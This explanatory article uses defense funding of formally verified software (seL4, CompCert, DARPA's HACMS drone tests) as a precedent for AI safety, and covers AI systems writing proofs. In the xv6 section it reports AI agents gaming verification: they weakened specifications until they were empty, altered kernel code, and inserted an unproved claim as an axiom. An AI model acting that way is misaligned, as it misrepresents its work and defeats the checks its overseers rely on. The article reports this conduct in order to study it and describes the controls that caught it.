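# Defense funding of formally verified software as a precedent for AI safety

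## Formal methods and the ways a state can pay for them

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying software or hardware and proving that it meets the specification. Since the 1970s, defense ministries have promoted them by funding research, rating commercial computers by the evidence for their security, and writing standards for the techniques suppliers use. Aviation authorities have not let aircraft fly until their makers showed that the software was fit for flight. Left to themselves, commercial developers have mostly tested their programs, fixed what broke and released them. This history is a long, uneven test of whether a government buyer can make a technology more verifiable than its market would.

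There are fairly good reasons to think the market produces too few proofs of software correctness. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, on a project at the US defense research agency DARPA, point out that society has traditionally not held software authors responsible for flaws in their code, and that verification delays products whose makers may be competing to release first. They expect full proofs of correctness to stay prohibitively expensive in sectors like web entertainment unless regulation, liability or insurance forces companies to produce them. The benefit is also hard to measure because, as *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) observes, a bug that is found and fixed early never causes a failure and leaves hardly anything to count. For the failures that do happen, the paper cites a rough estimate of what they cost the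 United States in 2022, $1.56 trillion.

### A specification, a proof and an assumption

Take a function that should return the larger of two whole numbers. In EPFL's *Tutorial* for Stainless, the Swiss university's verification tool, the function works by subtraction:

```
max(x, y):
    d = x - y
    if d > 0, return x
    otherwise, return y
```

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must and must not do. For example, if a program should return the larger of two numbers x and y, its specification is that the result r must satisfy r ≥ x and r ≥ y, and must equal either x or y.

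EPFL runs the function on (10, 5), (−5, 5) and (−5, −7), and it gives the right answer each time. Stainless then tries to prove the function correct for every input, but finds a counterexample at x = −2,147,483,648 and y = 2,147,483,647. The true difference is −4,294,967,295, which does not fit in the 32 bits the machine uses for a whole number, so it wraps around to 1. Since 1 is greater than 0, the function returns x, which is the smallest number that 32 bits can hold.

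About a quarter of all possible pairs trigger this bug, but three sensible-looking tests missed it because people tend to pick small numbers.

With exact arithmetic, the proof takes two lines. If d > 0, then x > y, and returning x satisfies all three conditions. Otherwise x ≤ y, and returning y satisfies them. A machine-checked proof is an argument like this, written so that a program can check every step. Stainless splits the proof into separate claims, one for each branch of the function and one that the subtraction cannot overflow, and tries to prove or disprove each automatically.

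EPFL offers two repairs, and both work by adding an assumption. The programmer can switch to integers of unlimited size, or can require that x and y are never negative, in which case their difference always fits in 32 bits. Either way the proof goes through. But the repaired 32-bit version comes with no promise about negative inputs, so whoever calls the function now has to guarantee that none arrive. Prevosto, in *ACSL Mini-Tutorial*, a guide to specifying programs in the language C, describes this as a contract between a function and its callers. (His own version of the function compares x and y directly and never subtracts, which removes the problem.)

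A proof is also only as good as its specification. Without the condition that r equals x or y, a function that always returns 2,147,483,647 passes. In Prevosto's example, a program should put two stored numbers in order, but its specification requires only that the first end up no larger than the second. A program that overwrites both with zero meets that specification. A program that runs forever also satisfies any condition on its result, unless the specification requires it to stop. Prevosto expects most real specifications to be partial in this way and has no general rule for how complete one should be.

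A proof about a program may also assume that the compiler translates it correctly and that the hardware runs it correctly. The best natural experiment on this point involves CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program does. Fisher and colleagues recount that in 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers, which he had found by feeding them random programs. Some were in CompCert, in a front end that the proof did not cover and in the description of the hardware that the proof took for granted. In CompCert's middle stages, which the proof did cover, six processor-years of testing found none of the bugs that the same method had found in every other compiler. This evidence comes from one compiler and one testing tool, but it is close to what one would hope to see from a verified compiler.

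### What testing can and can't do

A four-line function that takes two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible input combinations. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years. Testing therefore covers only a sample of the possible inputs, and the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra concluded in 1970 that it can reveal bugs but never prove that none remain. Bernardi and colleagues quote Amazon engineers on a bug in the company's DynamoDB database that had survived extensive design reviews, code reviews and tests.

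Testing can still be worth paying for. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) describes leaving formal methods for fuzzing, which means running a program on many random inputs, because fuzzing worked on industrial software with millions of lines of code and his proof tools did not. His group found bugs in every combination of graphics chip and driver it tried. Fuzzing would also have caught the faulty max function within a few tries.

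The case for proof is strongest for failures that random inputs would almost never trigger, and those failures matter more to a military buyer than their frequency suggests. Safety engineers have traditionally planned for random, independent faults, but Fisher and colleagues stress that an attacker studies a system and drives it into its failure modes. If one input in 10^19 gives access to the system, an attacker who knows about that input will send it.

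### From type systems to interactive proof

Fisher and colleagues arrange the techniques on a graph of effort against strength of guarantee, and the two rise together.

Type systems are among the cheapest formal methods. The programmer labels data by kind, and the compiler rejects a program that mixes the kinds up. This scales to as much code as people can write, but the guarantee is usually narrow, though designers can broaden it. *Combining Type Checking and Formal Verification for Lightweight OS Correctness* (2025) proposes expressing as many of an operating system's rules as possible through types, which takes little work beyond writing the code. It reserves formal proof for a few properties that types cannot express, such as that no two objects represent overlapping resources.

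Static analyzers examine code without running it. Facebook's tool Infer took four hours to analyze all of the company's Android and iOS code and under ten minutes to analyze a single change, so developers had to deal with its findings before their changes went in. To run that fast, it ruled out only two kinds of error, the use of a null pointer (a reference to nothing) and the failure to release resources such as memory.

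Model checkers explore every state that a model of the system can reach. They suit protocols and other designs with many interacting parts, where human intuition about rare events is bad. But ten components with ten states each can have ten billion joint states, and an eleventh multiplies that by ten. Engineers shrink the model by discarding detail, which can cause false alarms. Checking a model also doesn't verify code that departs from it. Amazon adopted model checking despite these limits, after an engineer there presented it to colleagues as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and avoided the words "formal methods".

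Deductive verifiers require more from the programmer, who writes conditions like the three for max into the code, plus hints about loops. An automatic solver then tries to prove that the code meets the conditions. Solvers improved a great deal in the 2000s. On one set of competition problems, the best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80, and the best of 2011 took 40 seconds on the same machine. But solvers are still unpredictable. Donaldson relays reports from Amazon Web Services that small, seemingly unrelated edits made finished proofs fail, which delayed deployments.

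Interactive proof assistants give the strongest guarantees, up to full functional correctness, which means the program does everything its specification requires. A person supplies the argument and the machine checks it. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues wrote that these tools could handle at most roughly 100,000 lines of code and required PhD-level skill. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a very small operating-system core that controls memory, communication and access for everything running on it.

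A designer can also avoid the choice by proving properties of only a small part of the system. A run-time monitor is a simple, checkable component that tracks a complex one and overrides it when it crosses a limit. The designer can then trust the limit without verifying the complex component.

A shortage of experts long limited the use of formal methods. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts in the world. Rough tools made the problem worse. The engineers who surveyed tools for *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (2026) assessed those they could easily install and whose documentation gave them confidence, which suggests that others were hard to install or poorly documented.

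AI is quickly reducing the effort that formal verification takes. Donaldson says models suddenly became much better at writing formal proofs in late 2025. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) describes AI agents verifying xv6, a small operating system used for teaching, for less than $3,000 in subscriptions plus the cost of some rented cloud machines. The humans sent 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words, and the agents ran for 2,153 hours. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), agents turned a mathematician's proof on paper into 1,938 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle, at a cost of $139.

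Nobody has to trust the model in such work, because the checker rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it. But the checker cannot detect a wrong specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects the difficulty to shift to writing the specification, and human reviewers in the Isabelle project already concentrated on whether the formal definitions and theorems matched the paper. xv6 is small, so results from it may not carry over to the software in a fighter jet. Still, a state that wants verified software in 2026 probably needs to pay for less proof-writing than its predecessors did, and for at least as much careful thought about what to prove.

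### Four routes of state demand

State demand here means money or market access that a government grants only if a product has a stated property. Governments have created this demand in four ways, which differ in who pays and what depends on the result.

| Route | Who bears the cost | What the state makes conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research grant | The state, wholly or mostly | The grant, on doing the research; no product has to use the result |
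| Rating for commercial products | The vendor, which hopes to recover it through sales | Government purchases, on reaching a given level |
| Standard that prescribes a method | The supplier at first, then the ministry through the contract price | The contract, on using a named technique |
| Certification before use | The maker, then its customers through higher prices | Permission to put the product into use, even for private buyers |

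A grant barely counts as demand by this definition, and it can't make anyone adopt the result. But the other routes may depend on grants, because a ministry can't sensibly require proofs that no tool can produce. DARPA's *Formal Methods Examples* says that several US agencies funded formal methods from early on, with spacecraft, flight control and secure communications in mind, and that for decades the tools could handle only very modest problems. Individual firms had little reason to pay for those decades of development.

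Under a rating system, of which the US Defense Department's Orange Book of the 1980s is the classic example, the vendor decides whether to seek a high rating. It will do so if the extra government sales outweigh the cost of producing the required evidence and the business it loses elsewhere by shipping late. That depends heavily on the government's share of the market and its willingness to reject an unrated product that has more features.

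A standard that prescribes formal methods prevents the supplier from skipping the proof, at least on that contract. But the proof only shows that the software meets the specification the supplier wrote, and a supplier under deadline has a strong incentive to write a weak one. The government therefore needs someone who can recognize a weak specification.

Certification has the longest reach because it also binds civilian buyers, but it is expensive. Fisher and colleagues write that process-based requirements such as DO-178, the standard for avionics software, dramatically increase development costs, though they think some of that effort could go into verification instead, possibly at lower cost. Certification can delay better tools as well as bad products. In 2017, CompCert still had to qualify under DO-178 before the aviation industry could use it, even though it was a formally verified compiler.

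One type of funding can lead to another. DARPA's HACMS program, which built hack-resistant vehicle software, was a research grant, but in 2017 Fisher and colleagues hoped that it would lead military agencies to require proofs of correctness in their calls for bids. Companies would develop the skills to win those contracts, then apply those skills to civilian products such as pacemakers and insulin pumps. This is the clearest statement of how a military buyer might shift a civilian market, though each step could fail independently.

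### Why AI safety researchers look at this history

People concerned with AI safety care about the precedent because of differential technological development, a term that Nielsen (2024) traces to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The idea is that societies can influence the order in which technologies arrive even where they cannot stop them, and should bring protective ones forward relative to dangerous ones. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a principle for governments and other funders, modeled on the early push for low-emission energy. It distinguishes safety technologies, which modify a risky technology to make it less harmful, from defensive ones, which reduce the risk without changing the technology, and from substitutes, which deliver similar benefits with less risk. Verification could serve as a safety technology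 when applied to an AI system itself, and as a defensive one when it hardens the computers that an AI system might attack. To apply the principle, someone must foresee which technologies will matter, and someone must be able to change their relative timing. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes feasible, and a later revision of their paper presents the approach as one of several ways to think about governing innovation. Defense funding of formal methods is mainly relevant to timing, because wealthy buyers have tried for about half a century to speed up a protective technology.

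## The seL4 proof and the cost of proving software correct

In 2009 a team at NICTA, Australia's national research center for information technology, finished a machine-checked proof that the C code of the seL4 microkernel meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. seL4 became the leading example of high-assurance software, whose important properties are supported by unusually strong evidence, often proof. It also set expectations about how much such software costs, which AI has only recently begun to overturn.

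### What seL4 does

Most of an operating system consists of file systems, device drivers and network code, and in an ordinary system a bug in any of these can compromise the whole machine. The seL4 kernel leaves out nearly all of this code. It provides threads, separate regions of memory, messages between programs and interrupt handling, and everything else runs on top as an ordinary program. But *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't extend to the complex parts outside the kernel, such as much of memory management.

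seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a reference to one of the kernel's objects together with a set of rights over it, and a program can affect an object only if it holds a suitable capability. Suppose a camera program's only link to the flight controller is a capability to send messages to a mailbox that the controller reads. An attacker who takes over the camera program can send bad messages, but can't read or overwrite the flight controller's memory. This is isolation, the guarantee that a fault or intrusion in one component cannot spread to another except through permitted channels. Designers can therefore run a full copy of Linux, bugs included, next to critical software, as DARPA's HACMS program later did in a helicopter.

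### From specification to binary

The top layer of the proof is an abstract specification of about 3,000 lines, written for the proof assistant Isabelle. It describes what each kernel call does to the kernel's state, but not how the call does it. The next layer is an executable specification closer to the implementation, followed by the C code. The NICTA team connected these layers by refinement, which means proving that a lower layer never does anything the layer above it rules out.

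Much of the work goes into invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every kernel operation. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li et al., 2026) includes an example about swapping two capabilities. The theorem has the form {P} C {Q}, meaning that if P holds and the program C runs, Q holds afterward. Here Q is the condition that the kernel contains no dangling pointers (references to objects that no longer exist). P is the same condition, plus the requirement that both capabilities sit in valid slots. The human proof has only three steps because the seL4 team had already written a tool that works backward from Q to the conditions that must hold before C runs. seL4 has more than 20,000 theorems, so tools like this account for a good part of the total cost.

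The 2009 proof covered seL4's C code but not the machine code that the processor runs. The team later added a tool that automatically proves that the machine code behaves as the C does, if the compiler has used only moderate optimization, so seL4's developers no longer have to trust the compiler or the linker.

A kernel can match its specification perfectly and still be insecure, because the specification itself might let any program read any memory. The team therefore also proved three security properties. Integrity means that a component cannot modify data without permission, availability means that it cannot interfere with another component's access to resources, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn information without permission. A supporting theorem shows that no component can gain more authority than the system's access policy predicts.

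Integrity carries over from the specification to the code fairly easily. If nothing the specification permits can violate integrity, and the code does only what the specification permits, the code can't violate integrity either. Confidentiality is harder because code can meet its specification and still leak secrets. For example, if a specification lets the kernel return any unused number, code that picks the number by copying part of another program's secret key still meets it. The developers had to modify seL4 before they could prove confidentiality. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) completed that proof for the kernel's C code, by then 8,830 lines, in *From General-Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*.

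### What the proof takes on trust

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts, within its operating limits and without tampering. The proof also takes for granted the code that starts the kernel, about 600 lines of handwritten assembly, and the management of caches and of the TLB, the processor's store of recent address translations. The developers have reviewed these parts carefully by hand.

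Devices are a larger gap in practice. Network cards and disk controllers often write to memory without going through the processor, and a misbehaving one could overwrite the kernel. According to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind seL4, the proof has to assume that such devices are absent or behave correctly, so the guarantee depends on someone verifying their drivers. Hardware can restrict where a device may write, but no verified version of seL4 takes that hardware into account.

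The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels. A program can sometimes infer what another is doing from how long its own memory accesses take, because the two share a cache. The proof assumes that the hardware model captures every relevant channel, and the developers write, "We know this not to be the case." On some x86 and Arm processors, software can't close all of these channels, because the chip offers no way to clear the shared state.

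A recent project suggests that some of these assumptions matter. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified the teaching system xv6 against a detailed model of a RISC-V processor, including startup, caches and direct memory access by devices. They found ten bugs in the kernel, including one in the startup code and a missing instruction to discard stale entries from the instruction cache. Both are in areas that seL4's proof assumes to be correct. xv6's developers had tested it only on an emulator, whose default settings hid the startup bug. seL4 may not have similar bugs, since it has had far more scrutiny than a teaching system. But the project also found an error in the RISC-V model itself, so even a proof that includes the hardware depends on an accurate model of it.

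### Which versions have a proof in 2026

The proof applies to particular configurations of the kernel on particular processors. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists proofs of functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, binary correctness and correct setup of the programs that run on the kernel for a version that runs on the Sabre Lite, a 32-bit Arm board. That version supports neither floating-point arithmetic nor the processor's hypervisor mode. The page still describes the security proofs for 64-bit Arm as in progress, but the verification company Proofcraft recently extended them to that architecture (seL4 Summit abstracts, 2026). Its engineers needed new proof techniques because some registers can keep their contents when the processor switches between programs.

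Proofs for the kernel's newer real-time features are still under way, and so is work on ruling out timing channels. The consultancy Colias Group is extending the tool that checks compiled code. One team had a prototype for running one kernel across many processor cores, but only a preliminary idea of how to prove it correct. These gaps are a problem for buyers, because a product can run seL4 and still fall outside the proof if its designers choose a different chip or turn on an unverified feature.

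### Who paid for it

Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* dates the functional correctness proof to 2009, and HACMS did not begin until 2012. The Australian public therefore paid for the central result through NICTA, and DARPA built on a proof it had not funded. The same is true of CompCert, the verified C compiler from the French public research institute Inria. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who helped run HACMS, cite both projects as evidence that formal methods had become practical.

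DARPA still funded a good deal of work. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, which describes how seL4 came to protect a helicopter, acknowledges sponsorship from DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The work included a platform that lets engineers describe a system as boxes and arrows and generates some of the connecting code and proofs about that code. Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in formal methods, then did most of the re-engineering.

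The idea behind seL4 also has a military origin. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace the security kernel, a small core that holds all of a system's security functions, to a 1972 study for the US Air Force. Defense money was therefore relevant. But HACMS on its own is weak evidence that a defense program can produce a breakthrough on demand, since the hardest proof already existed when HACMS started.

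### The price of a verified line

NICTA spent 20 person-years on the proof, about 11 on proving seL4 itself and 9 on tools, libraries and automation that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2 more. Proving the kernel correct therefore took five to ten times as much work as building it, depending on whether one counts the tools.

The table shows the cost for the 8,700 lines of C that the 2009 proof covered, based on 220 working days a year and $200,000 for a year of a specialist's time, including overheads. The dollar figures are only illustrative.

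| What the cost includes | Person-years | Lines of C per person-day | Cost per line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof only | 11 | 3.6 | about $250 |
| Proof and tools | 20 | 2.0 | about $460 |
| Proof, tools and the kernel itself | 22 | 1.8 | about $510 |

For a second, similar kernel, the top row is probably the better guide, because the developers could reuse the tools. None of the rows includes maintenance. A change to the kernel can break existing proofs and create new things to prove, so the proof work continues for as long as people develop the software.

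Estimates of the proof's length vary a lot. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) puts it at roughly 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of C. Another estimate, 480,000 lines, is for a kernel that has since grown to about 10,000 lines of C, and probably includes the security proofs and other later work. Dividing 480,000 by the original 20 person-years would therefore greatly overstate how fast the team worked.

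These rates look similar to those of the 1970s and 1980s, when users of Gypsy, an early verification system from the University of Texas at Austin, produced 2 to 6 verified lines a day. Faster computers and better provers barely changed that rate, but they let developers verify harder programs. Gypsy was a language designed for verification, whereas seL4's developers proved full functional correctness for fast, low-level C, which makes proofs difficult.

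CompCert took much less work, about 3 person-years. Its developers wrote most of the compiler in the proof assistant's own language, so they did not have to reason about it as a C program. A compiler's specification is also unusually easy to state, once its developers have defined exactly what C and assembly programs do. Effort per line in one project is therefore a poor guide to effort in another, and seL4's figure is probably most useful for estimating the work needed to verify small, intricate, performance-critical code.

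### How AI is changing the cost

Researchers have used seL4's theorems to test AI provers, and the scores have risen quickly. In the best earlier result that Zhang and colleagues cite, GPT-4 proved 27% of 340 selected theorems. Their own model, which is small enough for a company to run on its own machines, proved 52% of 660 theorems that the seL4 project designates as important. In March 2026, He and colleagues reported a score of 77.6% on a different, larger set.

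Their system builds a proof one step at a time. A small language model, trained on existing seL4 proofs, generates 128 possible next steps from what remains to be proved. Isabelle tries each one. The system repairs some of the failures, for instance by replacing a nonexistent lemma with a real one that has a similar name, and discards any position for which it finds a counterexample. It then continues from the most promising positions. If the search stalls, it calls Sledgehammer, Isabelle's standard automatic prover, which on its own proved 40% of the theorems.

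The 77.6% figure is correct, but it overstates how much labor the system would save, because many seL4 theorems are easy. The theorems it proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. Among 393 theorems whose human proofs ran to more than ten lines, it proved about 20%. Memorization is less of a worry, since the system still proved about 70% of the theorems from parts of the project left out of its training data. He and colleagues also estimate that the system would save experts 71% of their effort. They calculated this by giving it the opening lines of each human proof and checking when it could finish. This method treats every line as equally hard to write, but the opening lines may well contain the key idea.

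All of these tests gave the AI a finished theorem statement and a library of lemmas that experts had already organized. The xv6 project is a better guide to how much work a new verification effort would take. Kaashoek and Zeldovich directed AI agents that verified the whole kernel, 6,657 lines of C and assembly, in 102 days, including the time to build the verification framework. If both of them had worked on it every day, they would have verified about 33 lines per person-day, compared with 2 for seL4 when the work of building its tools is included.

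This sixteenfold gain has caveats. The two are among the most experienced people in the field, and they started from an existing logic for concurrent programs and an existing processor model. Their theorem does not guarantee that programs keep making progress, or that one program cannot read another's secrets (though NICTA's 20 person-years did not produce a confidentiality proof either). But their proof covers several cores running at once and applies directly to the compiled code, so in some respects they attempted more than the seL4 team did.

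The agents' proofs are also very long, at about 1.27 million lines, or 190 for each line of the kernel. A human team would find that much proof very hard to maintain, but whenever a change to the source altered the compiled kernel, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. If that holds for larger systems, maintenance may be where AI saves the most.

AI may also make it possible to verify more kinds of software. Fisher and colleagues attributed part of the earlier progress to teams that developed code and proof together instead of verifying existing programs. xv6 is an existing program that its developers wrote without verification in mind. The agents had to accommodate its oddities in their proof, and the humans changed little in the kernel beyond fixing bugs. This matters to defense ministries because they own a great deal of old code.

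An example from mathematics suggests how much less work a proof can take. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to its November 2026 report, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days.

### Why the specification becomes the main cost

Fermat's Last Theorem has a short specification: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. A mathematician can compare that sentence with its formal version in minutes and then ignore the rest of the proof.

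The main xv6 theorem describes what may appear on the screen when a user types certain commands. Stating it takes 4,627 lines of definitions, more than two-thirds the length of the kernel, plus about 21,000 lines that describe the processor. Readers have to understand or trust all of these lines to know exactly what has been proved.

Mistakes at this level are easy to miss. At one stage the project had a theorem stating that xv6's file system survives a crash. The theorem assumed that every reboot started from a fresh copy of the original disk, so it did not cover data that a crash might have damaged. The proof checker did not flag this because the proof was valid. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read it in full and learned of the problem only when they asked an agent whether all the current projects were finished.

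Agents can also make a proof easier by changing what it proves. Early in the project, they often weakened specifications, sometimes until they were empty. One agent could not prove a claim about creating files because the kernel had a bug. It first altered the kernel's source code, and on another attempt it added the claim as an axiom. An automatic report of every axiom behind the main theorem revealed the addition, and the researchers later separated specifications from proofs to make clear which files agents should not change. A government that pays for verified software would need similar controls, whether a person or a model writes the proofs.

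The people working on xv6 spent most of their effort deciding what to prove. Changing existing specifications was the slowest part. Agents were also poor at finding useful abstractions. In the file system, they reasoned about the raw contents of disk blocks, and their specifications became too long and fragile to use until the researchers made the agents describe files and directories instead. Other teams divide the work similarly. One summit abstract, from Kansas State University, describes agents that write component code and proofs for seL4-based systems, with set points at which people specify and check properties.

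It helps to prove a shorter statement from a long specification. seL4's integrity theorem, for example, shows that a detailed description of every kernel call implies a property that a buyer can understand. The xv6 theorem works the same way. If an agent gets the specification of an internal function wrong, the proof of the top-level statement usually fails, so people can concentrate on that statement and the hardware model.

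Cheap proofs also make specifications somewhat cheaper to write. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich were unsure of a specification, they sometimes asked an agent to prove it anyway, expecting the attempt to fail, and used the failure to find the cases they had overlooked. Few teams could have afforded to test specifications this way at seL4's original cost.

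## HACMS: verified software tested against hackers

DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) from August 2012 to April 2017 to test whether formally verified software would protect vehicles from attack. A proof about a kernel doesn't show that an aircraft running it would survive an attack. Researchers used formal methods to rebuild the software of several vehicles, and DARPA hired a red team (experts who attack a system to test it) to try to break into the vehicles before and after the rebuild.

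### The setup

Fisher and colleagues, who managed the program, assumed an attacker who has no physical access to the vehicle but knows everything about it, including its source code. They concentrated on remote attacks because a remote attacker can hit many vehicles at once over a wide area, while a physical attack on that scale would take far more resources. They also assumed that the hardware was correct, to limit the program's scope.

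The researchers worked on vehicles in pairs, one open and one restricted. The open aircraft was a hobby quadcopter that everyone on the program could study and modify. The restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. Only researchers with ties to Boeing could access the helicopter, so the others developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. According to *SMACCM*, Trustworthy Systems' page on the aircraft project, a separate Ground Team worked the same way with an Army robot and a self-driving heavy transporter.

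The program had three 18-month phases. At the end of each, the red team received working vehicles and judged how hard they were to break into and whether they still functioned properly. Testing both matters because a drone that ignores every command would be hard to break into but useless.

The red team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious flaws in all of them. The attackers connected to the quadcopter in mid-flight, made it stop accepting its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. Fisher and colleagues weren't surprised, since the manufacturer had probably worried more about making sure someone could always control the drone than about keeping strangers out.

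Boeing's engineers had been confident that their helicopter was immune to such attacks, according to a later case study, DARPA's *HACMS*. The red team broke into it in less than an hour. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team got in through configuration and memory errors in third-party components. It could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

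### Rebuilding the quadcopter

The original quadcopter ran one large block of software, with no real-time operating system and no security. The Air Team, made up of Rockwell Collins, Galois, Boeing, NICTA and the University of Minnesota, gave the aircraft a slightly more powerful processor and replaced the code piece by piece. By the end of the first phase, the aircraft had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, roughly four-fifths of the total according to DARPA.

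The team wrote much of this code in Ivory, a language that Galois created for the project. Ivory compiles to ordinary C but leaves out the features of C that most often let attackers in. It has no arithmetic on memory addresses and no null pointers, every array has a fixed length, and programs can't request memory from the heap while they run. These rules prevent a classic attack in which someone sends a message longer than the space set aside for it, and the excess overwrites neighboring memory with data the attacker has chosen.

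A companion language, Tower, describes the tasks that run on the aircraft and the connections between them. Tower's compiler turns that description into the C code that links the tasks and into a model of the system's architecture that other tools can analyze.

One such tool, AGREE, works with contracts like those between a function and its callers, but for whole components. It assumes that each component satisfies its contract and tries to prove that the whole system then satisfies its own. If it can't, it produces a counterexample. The team used AGREE to check the helicopter's rules about what each ground station may do. One station might have authority over the camera but not the route, and the aircraft must ignore any message that exceeds the sender's authority.

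Another tool, Resolute, builds an argument from the model and updates it when the design changes. For example, the claim that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station depends partly on the encryption algorithm, for which the team needs separate evidence. It also depends on whether the aircraft decrypts every command before acting on it, which Resolute checks by tracing the paths messages can take through the model.

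The team proved three properties of the rebuilt quadcopter. It is memory-safe, which rules out attacks like the overlong message. It discards any malformed or unauthenticated message. Its motor controller eventually responds to any valid message that reaches the quadcopter.

"High-assurance" is a weaker claim here than it may sound. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that Ivory on its own provides good evidence that code won't crash or corrupt memory, but not that it does what it should. This guarantee is much weaker than what NICTA proved about seL4, which is probably the main reason the team could cover so much more code. The first version also lacked some of the original's functions, including about a fifth of its satellite navigation between waypoints.

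### Verifying the container

In the second phase, the researchers deliberately put unverified software back in, because designers can rarely replace all the code in a real vehicle. They gave the quadcopter a second computer, the mission computer, to communicate with the ground and run the camera. The camera software ran on a full copy of Linux, which the team did not try to verify and expected to contain exploitable bugs. They relied on the verified seL4 kernel to confine Linux to a partition, a separate region with its own memory and only the connections that the designers allow.

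One component holds the encryption keys, and only that component can send messages to the flight computer. Linux can send messages to the encryption component but can't read its memory. If seL4 enforces these boundaries and the encryption component works, the keys stay secret and only authenticated commands reach the flight computer, whatever happens inside Linux.

Boeing's engineers did something similar with an existing helicopter. Its mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux as a single program. The engineers first moved all of it, unchanged, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This added no security, because an attacker who got in could still reach everything, but it made the later steps possible. Next, they split the program among several partitions and gave each only the connections it needed. They then rewrote the most critical parts, such as communication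 with the ground station, to run directly on seL4, and left the camera on Linux. More partitions would have contained damage better, but they would have taken more work and slowed communication between partitions. John Launchbury, one of the program managers, compared the process to retrofitting an old building against earthquakes.

Isolation let the team leave some critical software unverified. The helicopter's flight computer had unusual hardware that required VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a correctness proof. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the flight computer could communicate with the outside world only through the mission computer.

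But isolation is much less useful when the rest of the system needs the output of the unverified part. For example, the helicopter's camera can lock on to a point on the ground, calculate its coordinates and guide the aircraft into an orbit around it (McKenna 2017, *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*). A partition keeps compromised camera software away from the flight controls, but the software can still output false coordinates.

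The team had two defenses against this. The mission software checked the data it received from the camera, and in the third phase the team added a geofence, a run-time monitor that keeps the aircraft inside a defined area. The helicopter's geofence was proved functionally correct, and seL4 protected it from tampering. Within the permitted area, false data that passed the checks could presumably still misdirect the helicopter.

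### What the red team managed

The red team received the rebuilt quadcopter around the start of 2014. It had six weeks and all the source code and design documents, but failed in its task of disrupting the aircraft by radio. One of DARPA's penetration testers called the quadcopter probably "the most secure UAV on the planet."

The program's most informative test was in its second phase, in 2015. Over another six weeks, the attackers again failed to break in remotely. But this time the researchers had also given them root access to the Linux partition, so they could run any code there with administrator privileges. The attackers wrecked the camera application, as expected, but could not get out of the partition or disrupt the vehicle's flight.

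This result is better evidence than the first phase's because it doesn't depend on the attackers failing to find a way in. People regularly find new bugs in Linux, so a capable attacker would probably get in eventually. The test is also directly relevant to the isolation that NICTA had proved.

The third phase relaxed the rule against physical access and covered attacks by corrupt insiders and suppliers. In one attack, someone plugged an infected device into the USB socket that the helicopter uses to record flight data. On the original software, the virus spread from the data recorder to the camera and made it stow itself, ending the mission. In another, attackers used malware already in the camera software to try to change the helicopter's route and send it into simulated forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed on the rebuilt helicopter.

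In its final report, the red team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the formally verified components of the final vehicles. The team judged the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack", to a degree rare even among hardened systems in service. Some of the publicity was less careful. AFCEA headlined its article *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot*, although Fisher claimed only that the vehicles were provably invulnerable to large classes of attacks.

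In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and invited anyone to try to take control of it. Nobody succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. Visitors could again change the camera software however they liked. The drone could not fly because flight safety rules required DARPA to disable it.

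The DEF CON test adds only a little evidence to the earlier results. A convention lasts a few days, and visitors may not have prepared much, though the code had been public for years. DARPA also says that nobody has hacked the system to this day. That would be stronger evidence if the system were widely used, since few people have a reason to spend months attacking a research prototype.

### Which aircraft was under attack in flight

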